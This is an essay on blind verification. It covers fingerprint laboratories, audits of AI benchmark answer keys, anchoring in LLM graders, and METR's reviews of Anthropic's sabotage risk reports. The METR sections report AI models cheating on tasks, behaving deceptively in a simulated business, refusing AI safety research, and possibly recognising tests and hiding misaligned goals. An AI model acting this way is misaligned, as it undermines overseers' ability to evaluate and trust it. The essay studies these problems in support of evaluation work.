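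A laboratory's choice of which cases to blind can reveal the first conclusion too. If the laboratory follows OSAC's advice and blinds single identifications from database searches but few other cases, a verifier who receives a blind request can guess that the first examiner made an identification. Blinding every verification, or choosing the blind ones at random, avoids this. The materials sent to the verifier can also reveal the conclusion, for instance if they include prints from one finger after an identification and from all ten after an exclusion.

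A third examiner brought in after a disagreement is especially hard to blind. In *Study in Latent Print Conflict Management*, Rairden and Mozayani ask whether a verification that follows a conflict can be blind. An examiner who receives a print for a blind check may guess that two colleagues have disagreed about it, particularly in a small unit. The definition of *blind verification* in OSAC's lexicon covers knowledge of any other examiner's conclusions, but knowing that a dispute exists can suggest that the print is doubtful without revealing anyone's conclusion. A manager could disguise disputed prints by also sending the third examiner some undisputed ones.

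The main fix is to verify exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications. If that is too much work, a laboratory can verify a random sample of the exclusions and inconclusive results, or plant non-matching pairs among the identifications.

How much planted pairs help depends on how common they are. If one package in ten is a planted non-match, the verifier in the example starts from odds of 9 to 1 and ends with a 75% probability of a match. That is much better than near certainty, but she would still have reason to discount mild doubts. Planted pairs also let the laboratory measure errors. If verifiers reject all 50 planted non-matches, they probably accept fewer than about 6% of such pairs.

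The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) extended its programme of fake cases to fingerprints and DNA in November 2016. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports on 376 planted fingerprints from 144 cases. Clear prints were more than twice as likely as the worst ones to lead to a correct conclusion. These cases test the whole laboratory, but they are a weak test of verification, because the verifier sees a false match only if the first examiner has made one. To test verifiers, a laboratory has to plant a false match at the verification stage.

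Another procedure resembles a police line-up. The verifier compares the latent print with the suspect's print and several "fillers", which come from people who cannot have left the latent print, without knowing which print is the suspect's. If she picks a filler, the laboratory knows she has made an error. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments in which line-ups protected innocent suspects from false matches and reduced the effect of suggestive information. Using line-ups only for verification also reduced false matches, without straining resources.

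Those experiments tested the method on novices, and experts may be harder to mislead. The fillers also have to resemble the latent print as closely as the suspect's print does. This is difficult after a database search, because the search selects the suspect's print for its similarity to the latent print. The other candidates from the search are natural choices for fillers, if the laboratory can rule them out as the true source.

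### Six months of blind verification at the US Army laboratory

For six months, the fingerprint branch of the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory blindly verified all comparison conclusions in live cases, according to Wortman (2018), in *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*. Because the branch verified every conclusion, a request for verification did not reveal what the first examiner had concluded.

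The verifier received only the latent prints and the known prints that the first examiner had compared with them. She did not see his markings or conclusions. She also did not know whether the known prints came from a database search, or whether they belonged to a victim or someone else connected with the case. She could ask for task-relevant details, such as what surface the print was on. The two examiners then compared their conclusions, and the laboratory resolved and documented any differences.

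Wortman recorded how often the examiners disagreed and how long verification took, and compared both with the usual non-blind procedure. He presented the results at a conference, but the published abstract gives no figures. The trial therefore shows that a working laboratory could blind all its fingerprint verifications for half a year, but not how much longer verification took or how many more disagreements it produced. Wortman also observed how colleagues treated one another during the trial, which could matter as much as the extra time if frequent disagreements strain a small team.

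### Disagreements in Houston's casework

Kelley, Murrie and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Fingerprint Processing*, followed two years of fingerprint casework in Houston, covering 2,536 cases and 12 examiners. The laboratory verified conclusions in about 1,117 of the cases. Verifiers agreed with the first examiner in 93% of these, and the other 82 went to consultation.

These verifications appear to have been non-blind. Kelley and colleagues list blind verification among the changes they hoped to study later, and describe their figures as a baseline for comparison. The laboratory verified every decision in violent crimes but generally only identifications in property crimes, so verifiers in property crimes could have guessed the first conclusion even if it had been hidden.

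The 93% also applies to whole cases, many of which contained several prints, so agreement on individual prints was probably higher. Calculating a conformity rate would require a blind comparison from the same laboratory.

The 82 cases contained 132 disputed prints. In 43 of them, the examiners disagreed about whether the print was good enough to use. The other 89 disputes were about the comparison:

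| First examiner's conclusion | Became an identification | Became inconclusive | Became an exclusion | Stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | – | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Inconclusive | 12 | – | 10 | 2 |
| Exclusion | 22 | 15 | – | 1 |

Kelley and colleagues report that the verifier's view prevailed in 72% of consultations. Disputed identifications survived about half the time, but only one of 38 disputed exclusions did. A verifier who has found matching details can point to them on the screen and show the first examiner what he missed. Whether an identification rests on too little detail is more a matter of judgement.

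If the 22 new identifications were correct, non-blind verifiers do catch erroneous exclusions, although they caught none in Langenburg's small experiment. But nobody routinely checked exclusions in property crimes, so errors like these would have gone unnoticed there.

These verifiers objected even though they knew their colleague's answer, so they had probably found something specific. Blind verifiers would also record disagreements over close calls, which they might win less often. The 72% therefore does not mean that second examiners are generally better than first ones, but it does show that these first examiners were willing to change their minds. In the Dutch firearms laboratory, by contrast, status gave some examiners an advantage.

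*Resolving Latent Conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that when consultation fails in Houston, the dispute goes to a supervisor or to the section's examiners for a collective decision. This happened in only eight cases in two years, involving ten prints. The first conclusion stood for five prints and changed for the other five.

### What blinding costs

How much work blind verification adds depends on a laboratory's current procedure. OSAC recommends that even non-blind verifiers complete and document their own examination before looking at the first examiner's markings. Blinding adds little examination time in laboratories that already do this. However, OSAC notes that some laboratories let the verifier work directly from a colleague's notes, and blinding in those laboratories requires a second full examination. In either case, someone also has to prepare the packages.

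Blind verification will also produce more disagreements to settle. Houston's non-blind verifications led to 82 consultations in two years. If the conformity rate there was 0.15, as in English breast screening, blind verification would have led to about 96, or one more every seven weeks. If it was 0.70, as among Dutch firearms examiners, the total would have been about 273, or nearly two more per week. Neither rate comes from fingerprint casework, so Houston's own could lie outside this range.

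The rule for settling these extra disputes determines how many correct identifications they put at risk. Rairden and Mozayani surveyed a mailing list of about 700 people interested in fingerprints and received 47 replies. In 72% of the replies, the laboratory's policy was to report the more cautious result, that the print was inconclusive or of no value. Under such a rule, Houston's 22 exclusions could not have become identifications. Only 17% said the final report mentioned the conflict. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent American laboratories, but it suggests that a laboratory should review its conflict rules before it starts blinding.

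A laboratory with only two or three people may have nobody to act as case manager, and everyone may know who is working on what. Such a laboratory can send unmarked fingerprint images to another laboratory and verify that laboratory's prints in return. This works only if the outside examiners do not know why they were asked, which was the public defender's concern in Rhode Island. An examiner working alone can still use linear sequential unmasking, which only requires her to record her reading of the evidence before opening the file with the suspect's print.

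Critics also object that blinding removes useful context. The surface a print was on, or whether it was left in blood or sweat, can explain a distortion that would otherwise look like a difference between two fingers. The Army's procedure therefore lets the verifier ask for these details, and she can see the first examiner's observations after recording her own.

A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that blind verification catches more errors in fingerprint work than non-blind verification. Blinding keeps a confirmation independent, but a laboratory that wants verification only to catch mistakes, and does not present it as independent support, has less reason to blind its verifiers.

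### Examiners who see bias mainly in others

Some examiners think these procedures are unnecessary because they believe they can set a colleague's opinion aside. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. Of these, 71% considered bias a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole and 52% in their own specialty, but only 26% thought it affected their own judgements. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

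Psychologists call this pattern a "bias blind spot". The percentages alone do not prove that anyone was mistaken, because if bias affected a quarter of examiners, there would be good reason for concern about the whole specialty, yet the other three quarters would be right to say that it did not affect them. The belief that willpower can prevent bias is easier to doubt. In the skin biopsy trial, pathologists who said that a first diagnosis did not influence them still moved towards the one they saw, and an examiner cannot know what she would have concluded without seeing it.

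Laboratories should not let examiners decide when they need blinding, because those most confident of their independence would ask for it least, whether or not their confidence was justified.

### Standards and adoption

Blind verification of fingerprints remains a recommendation in the United States. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (ASB) turned OSAC's draft into *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022) and added to it in June 2024. A public commenter on the draft noted that "shall" statements now belong only in standards, and no longer in best-practice documents (ASB, 2022).

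The FBI has gone further than the recommendations require. By 2011 it had introduced blind verification for fingerprints, documents, firearms and trace evidence, according to *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification* (Suchma, 2011).

There seems to be no national count of laboratories that verify blind. The nearest figure is for blind proficiency tests, in which examiners do not know that a case is a test. Neuman, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*, cite a 2014 government survey of 409 publicly funded laboratories, in which 97% used proficiency tests but only 10% used blind ones. To learn more about verification, they turned to laboratories' written procedures and had collected 23. Laboratories that publish their procedures may not be typical, and a written rule does not guarantee that the blinding works,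 as Rhode Island found.

OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations*, approved in September 2025, recommends blind verification but acknowledges that OSAC has no data to support the advice. It calls the practice costly and says OSAC knows of no complete, well-designed published study of its costs and benefits compared with non-blind verification. One research team had attempted a comparison in 2021 but had not published it. OSAC rates the research as a medium priority and says that good results could justify replacing "should" with "shall".

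## Checking the answer keys and grades of AI benchmarks

Researchers compare AI models by giving them the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Each benchmark has an answer key, which contains the correct answer to each question or, for programming tasks, tests that a correct solution must pass. A grader, usually a program or another language model, checks each response against the key and marks it right or wrong.

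Benchmark users treat the answer key as ground truth, but it can contain mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions with a language model as the grader. The grader's instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This makes the grading consistent, but any error in the key also makes the scores wrong.

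Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that 15% of the answers in a key are wrong and that models never give those wrong answers. A model that can answer 10% of the questions then scores 8.5%, only 1.5 points too low. A perfect model scores 85%, and another model could only beat it by reproducing the key's mistakes.

### Solving a question or reading its answer

The people who check an answer key are called validators. A validator can solve the question before seeing the author's answer, or read the answer and say whether it looks right.

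Rein and colleagues (2023) checked GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, by having experts answer each question before seeing the question writer's explanation. The experts, who had a PhD or were studying for one, chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. After reading the explanations, they attributed roughly a quarter to a third of their disagreements to their own errors.

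The rise from 65% to 74% could reflect corrected errors or persuasion. An expert can check the steps of an explanation and may find a real slip in her own calculation. But once she knows she disagrees with the author, she may look for the mistake only in her own work, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might convince her too. To tell the two apart, a benchmark's organisers could give some validators a plausible explanation of a wrong answer and count how many accept it. Because the experts answered before seeing the explanation, the 65% still measures independent agreement.

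When an expert answers a question without seeing the key, how much her agreement with it proves depends on the type of question. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a multiple-choice key are correct, and that experts choose the right one of four options 65% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. If an expert agrees with the key's answer, the probability that it is correct rises to 98%. If she disagrees, the probability falls only to 78%, so one disagreement is a reason to recheck the answer but not to change it. Agreement is stronger evidence when the expert has to produce a number or formula, because two people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one by chance.

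In Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers read each question together with its author's answer and reasoning. Phan and colleagues asked them to check that the answer made sense, but let them skip this if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Each question received one to three such reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the next round, other reviewers could see this feedback when they graded the questions, so that round was not blind either. Phan and colleagues also told them in the grading guide that questions good enough to include usually had a score of 3 from the previous round, which encouraged them to anchor on the earlier score.

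If each question took an hour to solve blind, specialists would need 2,500 hours to solve all 2,500 once, twelve times as long as giving each a five-minute reading.

The way the organisers selected questions may explain many of the errors, whatever the reviewers saw. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong key passes that test almost automatically. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed and that went on to human review. If each attempt was a separate question, and 3% had a wrong key that no model matched, those errors would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

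FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but it does not say whether the vetters solved them before seeing the answers. The benchmark's errors are therefore not evidence for or against non-blind checking. A blind check of the whole set would have been a large project, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

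### What later audits found

Several groups have since re-examined the answer keys. Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026), and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers part of its physics. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026. OpenAI examined two programming benchmarks, whose tasks come from real changes to software, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

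| Benchmark and auditor | Items checked | How the check worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues | A sample of 200 | Experts reviewed the questions, and authors could reply to objections | Experts disputed an estimated 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Outside experts saw the answer and reasoning, models solved the question independently, and in-house experts weighed both | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
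| Humanity's Last Exam, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions, text only, with exact answers | Close review of the reference answers | 16 incorrect or physically impossible |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | The full set | AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500, which one model often failed | At least six engineers judged each task separately, and another team re-checked any flaw they reported | At least 59.4% flawed |
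| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 of 731, which an automated filter had flagged | Five engineers per task saw the reference solution, but formed a judgement before using the AI analysis | 249 broken |

Error estimates for Humanity's Last Exam differ partly because the auditors had different rules for handling disagreements. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues then had several experts review biology, chemistry and health questions and let the question writers reply. They put disagreement at about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

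Phan and colleagues see the lower figure as more accurate, because in several cases one reviewer knew something essential that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. That is a good argument for having several reviewers. The question authors' replies are harder to assess, because authors reply only when a reviewer objects. Nobody argues the other side when a reviewer wrongly accepts an answer, so the replies can only lower the estimated error rate, whether they are correct or merely persuasive.

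Only some of the 1,143 questions that Zhai and colleagues revised had wrong answers. Other defects included ambiguous wording, faulty reasoning and formatting errors. The test scores roughly indicate how many defects affected grading. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, and both versions contained the same items, between about a sixth and a third of the test's questions had such an error.

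Some of that gain could also come from changing the key to match the models. Zhai and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Alibaba, used models to find doubtful questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. A model also can't check a key blind if the answer was in its training data, because it will confirm a wrong answer it has memorised. Humanity's Last Exam is public, so models may have been trained on its answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

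In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that a human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The error rate was slightly lower among the hardest problems (19 of 50) than among the rest (128 of 300). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. The errors in the old key therefore distorted the models' scores more than their ranking.

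OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). These were the most suspicious tasks, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed. Choosing tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, such as one that required a function name the task description never mentioned. But this method is likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because a model passes those easily.

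The flawed tasks had already passed a review by independent experts. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 remained in the benchmark. The reviewers missed these flaws, perhaps because it is hard to foresee every correct solution that a test might reject. Independent examiners can also all miss the same thing in difficult fingerprints and skin biopsies.

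The SWE-bench Pro audit came closest to blind verification. The engineers formed their own judgement of each task before using the AI system's analysis, but OpenAI says they assigned their labels after using it, so the labels may partly reflect that analysis. The engineers did not simply follow it, since they called 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher.

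The engineers received only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common label for a task. Either the filter was very accurate or the engineers expected to find flaws, much as a fingerprint verifier who receives only identifications can expect a match. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations and given an error rate for the 445 tasks that neither group reviewed. If 5% of those were broken, the total would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37% of the benchmark.

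### Language models that see an earlier verdict

Language models now also work as second examiners, often with an earlier score or label in their instructions. The breast screening experiments, by contrast, tested how an AI's answer affects a human reader.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In the blind condition, the models received only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the other condition, the instructions also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below 4. Each model graded each text hundreds of times.

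| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell by more than chance would explain for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. For the two larger Llama models, the changes in pass rate could be due to chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the differences between them follow no clear pattern of size or quality, so the table is a poor guide to how newer models behave.

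The earlier score was only one cause of the lower grades. In one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the instructions said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when they also gave an attempt number and a score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so the drop looks more like a response to being told that the text had failed before than like anchoring on a number. In one summary task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27 points, as anchoring would predict.

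Code reviews showed the weakest effect, an average fall of 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Code may give a grader more definite facts to check, but there were only five code reviews and the models' results on them varied.

Even a real earlier score would have justified only a small change in the grade, because the text was supposedly a revision of the attempt that received that score.

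Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three classes according to whether the messages complied with the rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of those 222 correctly when it didn't see the older model's wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did.

GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label for 65.8% of these messages without seeing the label, and for 81.5% after seeing it. The corresponding conformity rate is about 0.46, though most of the repeated errors would have occurred anyway, as with the mammograms that misled both the AI system and the radiologists.

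The older model had classified the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them. The conformity rate across the 219 messages was only about 0.08. It was probably lower than for the older model's genuine errors because those tend to occur on ambiguous messages, where GPT-4.1 was also unsure, whereas a random label is often plainly wrong. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites similar evidence from Temkit (2026), who found in 12 models that the positive or negative tone of earlier conversation shifted later judgements most on items the model was uncertain about.

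All the labels in this experiment were wrong, so the experiment shows only the harm from seeing an earlier verdict and not the help that correct labels might have given. On its own, GPT-4.1 classified about 49% of all the messages correctly, no better than the older model, so giving some weight to the older model's label would have been sensible.

### Warnings and separate first answers

Telling a model to ignore the earlier verdict has had mixed results. With this warning, GPT-4.1 was equally accurate on the 219 messages whether or not it saw a wrong label, and it switched only 7 of 163 correct answers to that label. In a test on one summary, the warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score. Instructions to reason step by step increased that effect from 0.43 to 0.63 points and did not clearly help with the messages.

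A warning can also make a model ignore useful information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether documents were up to date. Giving them a record led them to miss errors that they caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the errors it had made them miss, and Claude caught seven of its eight. But the record had also reduced false alarms, and with the warning these returned to about their earlier level. The models seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, when it would have been best to weigh both. The test used only 24 pairs of documents.

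The grading procedure may matter more than a warning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave model graders true, false or meaningless labels and measured how much of any change in their verdicts was towards the label. With true labels and the ordinary procedure, all of it was, for every model, though this does not mean that the models always adopted the label. One alternative procedure brought the measure close to zero for most models in at least some of the tests.

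Asking for the model's own answer first is the closest equivalent to blind verification, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that screens cryptocurrency transactions, tested both inserted scores and a "blind-first" arrangement. It changed the order of the steps rather than the wording of the instructions because earlier research had found that instructions to ignore a number did not work. It also points out that a fixed rule in such a system may read the same score as the model, so the two may agree merely because both depend on that score.

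It is much easier to hide an earlier verdict from a model than from a person, who may hear it from a colleague. The operator can leave the verdict out of the model's instructions. If the verdict might be useful, the operator can run the model on the same items in two separate sessions, first without the verdict and then with it, and keep both sets of answers. Comparing them shows how much the model conforms to the verdict. This comparison is hard to make with human examiners because they may remember their first answers.

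## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety findings

AI developers publish safety findings, in which they argue that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm. An external evaluator can check these by reading the developer's report, re-analysing its data or running new tests.

In a safety report, the developer argues for a conclusion, so anyone who reviews the report learns that conclusion before checking the evidence. An evaluator could re-analyse data, such as records of what a model did in a test, before reading the conclusion, though the developer chose the tests and may have labelled the results. An evaluator who runs her own tests needs neither the report nor the labels, but she may still know the conclusion because developers usually publish their findings when they release a model.

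METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed developers' reports and made its own assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside these companies.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs its own tests, which can add to what a developer knows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that its earlier models sometimes refused tasks related to AI safety research, and that this was "especially prevalent" in the institute's testing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. The models were already public, so the testers could have read the other company's safety findings first,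 but their results did not depend on those findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR has reviewed that report and two later ones. The last row of the table counts METR's ratings of Anthropic's individual claims in the final version of each review.

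| | Pilot report on sabotage | Second report on sabotage | Report section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| What Anthropic sent first | Draft report | Draft report | Confidential supplement on the evidence |
| METR published | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
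| METR's ratings | 14 agree, 2 mostly agree | 10 agree, 4 mostly agree, 1 uncertain | 4 agree, 1 uncertain |

METR knew Anthropic's conclusion from the start of each review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that a few METR staff had already given informal feedback on earlier drafts. Soon after the review began, Anthropic also sent METR a draft assessment of the report by one of Anthropic's internal teams. The reviewers therefore had two earlier opinions before forming their own.

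METR kept one part of its first review blind. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, for example that no one had trained it to hide a capability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts would match. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that they could object to anything false. These two safeguards conflict, because employees who have read the answers can no longer give an independent account. Holding the interviews before circulating the answers would avoid this problem.

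METR found a factual error even though it knew Anthropic's conclusion. Evaluators look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This text is less trustworthy if training has put pressure on what the model writes there. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

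Anthropic and METR both revised their documents during the first review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Readers cannot see the earlier version, so they cannot tell whether METR dropped a given objection because Anthropic had improved the report or because Anthropic had persuaded METR.

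In 2026 METR made such changes easier to follow by publishing two versions of its review of the second sabotage report. After two weeks METR had sent Anthropic a draft review, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues and listed each in an appendix. It also marked the issues it dropped or downgraded because of private explanations. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers can see that Anthropic gave an explanation, but they have to trust METR that it was good.

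METR's two main objections to the second report were that Anthropic had shown too little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do, and that its tests for bad intentions might have failed because the model could recognise that it was being tested. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend). It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

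Evidence from outside the report contributed to these objections. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. METR warns that it tested the two models differently, so the increase is uncertain. Other researchers had seen Opus 4.6 behave deceptively in a simulated business. An evaluator who knew only the tests Anthropic chose to report would have had less reason to doubt them.

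### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could. Three had initially called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but Anthropic counted all five as negative after contacting them about their answers.

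Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but Anthropic did not question the 11 whose answers implied low risk. Suppose a quarter of each group would have changed their answers after a conversation. Questioning only the five would leave about four who thought the model could do the job, but questioning everyone would leave six or seven, because two or three of the 11 would also have changed their minds. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam had the same problem, because authors replied only to reviewers who objected.

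In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. For its next review, METR received more details of the follow-up and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review of the section on automated research. It had repeated a mistake in Anthropic's summary and corrected it only after looking more closely at the data. Even an independent reviewer cannot find this kind of error from a summary alone.

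METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises further problems with the survey's wording. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a capability level that required stronger precautions. The table containing the crucial question described the abilities as ones "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do. The lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

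METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research during months of public use. This shows that a reviewer who knows the developer's conclusion can still judge the argument for it separately. But METR already knew the conclusion when it decided that the evidence from outside the report was strong enough to support it.

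### What METR's agreement is worth

Across the three reviews, METR rated 36 claims. It agreed or mostly agreed with 34 and was uncertain about two. METR may have agreed because Anthropic's claims were sound, and it rated most of them after Anthropic had revised its drafts. Knowing Anthropic's conclusions may also have made the reviewers more likely to agree. No conformity rate can be calculated, because no METR reviewer judged the same evidence without knowing Anthropic's conclusion.

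The conformity model does, however, suggest how to interpret such a review. Suppose an evaluator judging alone would agree with 90% of sound safety findings and 30% of unsound ones. Her agreement is then three times as likely for a sound finding as for an unsound one. If she knows the conclusion and adopts it half the time (a conformity rate of 0.5), she agrees with 95% of sound findings and 65% of unsound ones, so her agreement is only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound finding.

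A reviewer's objections are just as informative when she knows the developer's conclusion, provided that she is as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right. For example, she might object to 70% of unsound findings and 10% of sound ones when judging alone, and to 35% and 5% when she knows the conclusion. In both cases, she is seven times as likely to object to an unsound finding as to a sound one. Her agreement is weaker evidence when she knows the conclusion, because she then accepts 65% of unsound findings instead of 30%. Readers of METR's reviews should therefore take its objections at face value and discount its agreement, though nobody has measured by how much.

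METR discloses other limits on its independence. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read all three reviews before publication, and it made no changes to the first. In 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR wanted to limit to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and says this did not affect its main conclusions.

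According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even without being paid.

### Embedded evaluators and the order of information

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies promised in the accord to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the accord is voluntary.

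Anthropic announced in October that METR staff had begun work with access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

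Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Like METR in its earlier reviews, SecureBio starts from a document that already contains the developer's conclusion.

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes a six-week study of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff may read both records of earlier tests and the safety-case documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. The published terms do not specify which they should read first. Reading the test records first would take no extra work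 and would let them form a judgement before seeing OpenAI's argument.

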